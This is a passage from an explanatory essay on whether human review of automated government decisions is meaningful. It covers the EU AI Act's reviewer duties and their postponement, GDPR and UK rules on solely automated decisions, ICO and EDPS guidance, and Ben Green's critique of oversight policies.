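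The Act is stricter about software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The Sydney officers' error rates give a rough idea of the effect, although they were comparing live people with photographs. A single officer accepted 14 percent of false matches and rejected 6 percent of genuine ones. Requiring two such officers to agree would cut false acceptances to about 2 percent but raise rejections of genuine matches to about 12 percent, if their mistakes were independent.

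The two-person rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are some of the settings where a false match can do the most harm. Article 26 still forbids police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a match from recorded material, so at least one person must be involved.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

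Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed by use, including public administration | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
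| Intended for public authorities and already on the market | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Under the last row, an agency that introduced a benefits system in 2027 would have until August 2030 to give it reviewers who meet the Act's standard, as long as nobody significantly changed the system's design. Data protection law applies in the meantime.

The same regulation weakened a separate duty toward staff who use any kind of AI. Organizations used to have to ensure that these staff understood AI well enough, but now they must "take measures to support" that understanding and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stated reason is the burden on businesses, especially small ones. The change may matter less for review than it seems, because general courses about AI have not reliably made people good at catching its errors.

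The European Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, with particular attention to the needs of groups that include local public authorities. The guidelines could explain how much time counts as adequate support, but the amendment does not require this.

### How much involvement counts as "meaningful"

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Read literally, the rule would not apply to a decision that an official had approved with a single click. Guidance from European data protection authorities therefore says that oversight must be more than a "token gesture".

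Green reports that this guidance and its UK counterpart also warned that if reviewers agree with the software too often, the decision may count as solely automated. The rate of agreement is a poor test, because a reviewer who overrode accurate software at random would look more independent than one who accepted everything, but would make the decisions worse. An agency worried about the test could easily encourage such overrides.

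Section 80 of the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Under it, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define the phrase, but anyone applying it must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

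The new rules allow more automation than before. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describing a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An agency that makes significant decisions by software alone must tell people about those decisions and let them respond, have a human intervene and contest the result. If a decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, the agency also needs the person's explicit consent or a legal basis that meets a public-interest condition.

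The intelligence services face a much lower standard. Their decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a person to accept, reject or influence them. A process in which the official never used that opportunity would still satisfy the wording.

### The UK regulator's draft guidance

The ICO published *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), for consultation on 31 March 2026. Under the draft, a reviewer should have the authority to change the outcome, consider the relevant data, and have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The review must take place before the decision affects anyone, and the organization should record how the reviewer was involved.

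These criteria are more demanding than the statute's single phrase, but they might not have helped Ruth. They require training in the system, but her reviewer also needed to know how to convert two weeks' pay into a monthly figure. The draft specifies when review must happen but not how long it should take. A record that the reviewer considered the file would not show whether they noticed the dates on the pay stub.

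The ICO wants reviewers to meet the criteria in every case and says ad hoc spot checks are not enough. Agencies may still send only doubtful cases to a person, but the decisions that nobody reviews will count as solely automated, so the claimants affected must get the safeguards.

The rule also gives agencies an incentive to treat human involvement as meaningful, because the safeguards apply only when it is not. An agency that wrongly counts a hurried sign-off as meaningful can deny a claimant both a proper review and the safeguards for automated decisions. The claimant may have other protection. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on UK law, notes that many decisions outside these rules still carry duties of human review and transparency. However, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organizations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

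### When the EDPS expects oversight to work

In its 2025 paper, the EDPS, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines oversight as meaningful only if it improves the quality of the system's decisions. Review that makes decisions worse would not meet that definition. The EDPS offers the paper as advice and disclaims any legal interpretation.

It adopts four conditions from work by Sterz and colleagues. The system must give reviewers a way to intervene. Reviewers must have the information they need to judge its output, be free in practice to override it, and have "fitting intentions", meaning they are trying to prevent harm to the people affected.

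The last condition depends on management as much as on character. In the EDPS's account of Robodebt, the Australian debt scheme, many of the employees formally responsible for validating debt notices processed them without proper review. Their performance targets rewarded issuing more notices over issuing accurate ones, and better training would not have changed that.

The EDPS also asks organizations to give reviewers enough time, stable working conditions and training that includes examples of the system's failures. It recommends external audits of reviewers' behavior and standard measures of their performance. The table compares these recommendations with the legal texts.

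| Text | Competence | Authority to override | Time | Evidence that review works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Required | Required | Not specified | No test specified |
| UK statute | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| ICO draft guidance | Knowledge of the system | Required | Before the decision takes effect, but no minimum | Record of involvement only |
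| EDPS advice | Subject expertise and training | Required | "Sufficient" | Audits and standard measures |

### Green's objections and proposal

Green's first objection to human oversight policies is that people cannot do what the policies ask, which he bases on experiments and court studies like those described earlier. He argues that even "meaningful" oversight fails because officials often already have the power to override recommendations and use it badly, explanations can make them trust wrong answers, and training does not eliminate automation bias.

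Evidence published since 2022 shows that conclusion is too broad. In the Colorado child-protection trial, most overrides of the highest scores appeared sound, and auditors judged most overrides of the VA's rating software to be justified. These staff had information the software lacked, or were correcting simple rules with known gaps. The objection remains strong for reviewers who see the same few facts as the software and try to predict the same outcome more accurately.

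Green's second objection is that requiring a reviewer makes faulty systems seem acceptable. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion" that staff would review. Green argues that if officials must often override software because nobody trusts it, the agency should improve the software or stop using it. His objection would apply even if reviewers were excellent, because a good reviewer might make it easier to keep a system that should not exist, such as one that violates people's rights.

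The advice to fix or abandon the software is sensible for a calculator that produces wrong figures, but less convincing for a tool that is useful though incomplete. Staff in Colorado seem to have made better decisions with the score even though it did not account for the new allegation.

Green would require agencies to justify their plans before they adopt an algorithm. The proposal would prohibit some uses. For the rest, the software's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. If the rules are clear and the software has passed rigorous tests, it could make most or all of the decisions. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is unreliable, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people should use the software only if research shows that it helps them.

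Under Green's proposal, an agency planning to use reviewers would have to test how people work with the software, first with lay people in a laboratory and then with practitioners. It would keep monitoring the reviewers after the launch, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

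The test outlined earlier would cost around $35,000, so expense is not a strong argument against this plan. A bigger problem is that laboratory results may not carry over to an office with a backlog, so the plan would depend heavily on the later monitoring. Keeping decisions with unaided people until the evidence arrives also has a drawback, because they make mistakes.

When Green wrote, the AI Act was still a proposal, and he complained that no policy defined meaningful oversight or required agencies to test people with the software in advance. The ICO's draft now offers criteria, and the EDPS, which cites Green, supports public evaluation and approval before deployment. But neither Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act nor the new UK provisions require an agency to show before deployment that its reviewers catch errors.

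### Reasons for review other than accuracy

A reviewer who doesn't improve accuracy could still be worth having. Green's article gives several reasons, although he doubts that current policies deliver these benefits. Many people find it dehumanizing to be judged by a machine. Fair procedure requires that people can inspect and challenge a decision. Some cases are too unusual for any rule written in advance, and Binns, whom Green cites, argues that justice for an individual requires human judgment when a decision depends on ethics and context. A named official can also be held accountable for the result.

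These reasons support some kinds of review much better than others. Ruth never meets the reviewer who approves her denial and cannot tell them that her employer pays her every two weeks, so the review gives her no hearing, however careful it is. A phone call before the decision would give her one, and so would the UK right to respond to an automated decision. An agency that values a hearing should therefore use its reviewers' time to talk to claimants, which may also reveal facts missing from the file.

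The need for discretion justifies human review only where the law allows discretion. A judge may consider a young defendant's immaturity, for example, but a benefits reviewer cannot waive an income limit out of sympathy. Software can also narrow the discretion that the law allows. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and lay people gave more weight to risk, and less to other considerations, after seeing a risk score.

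Accuracy also matters to dignity. When a family is wrongly refused food money, a person's signature on the letter does not make the refusal respectful. It may be reasonable to accept a small loss of accuracy in exchange for a real hearing or a humane exception. An under-trained reviewer with five minutes and a summary screen is unlikely to provide either, and may not be able to explain the decision to the person it affects.

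### Blame without control

Holding someone accountable is fair only if they could have acted differently. The EDPS uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation.

Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers who used it. The chief called their investigation "sloppy", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. But the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Software like that is safe only if staff reject nearly every match, and the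 department's leaders chose to rely on them to do so.

Reviewers in benefits offices have even less control over the causes of many errors, because they do not choose the software, the number of files in the queue or the rule for averaging wages. Fear of blame can also distort their decisions, as it may have done among Kentucky's judges.

On paper, Article 26 of the AI Act makes the agency responsible for assigning competent reviewers and supporting them, so an agency that gives the job to someone untrained is itself at fault. The EDPS recommends that investigators look for the causes of an error in the system's design, procedures and workload before they blame the operator. They can do this only if the records show those conditions. If a log contains only a name and the word "approved", investigators can tell whom to blame but not why the mistake happened. It would help if the log also showed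 what was on the screen, how many cases the reviewer had that day and whether a manager had discouraged overrides.
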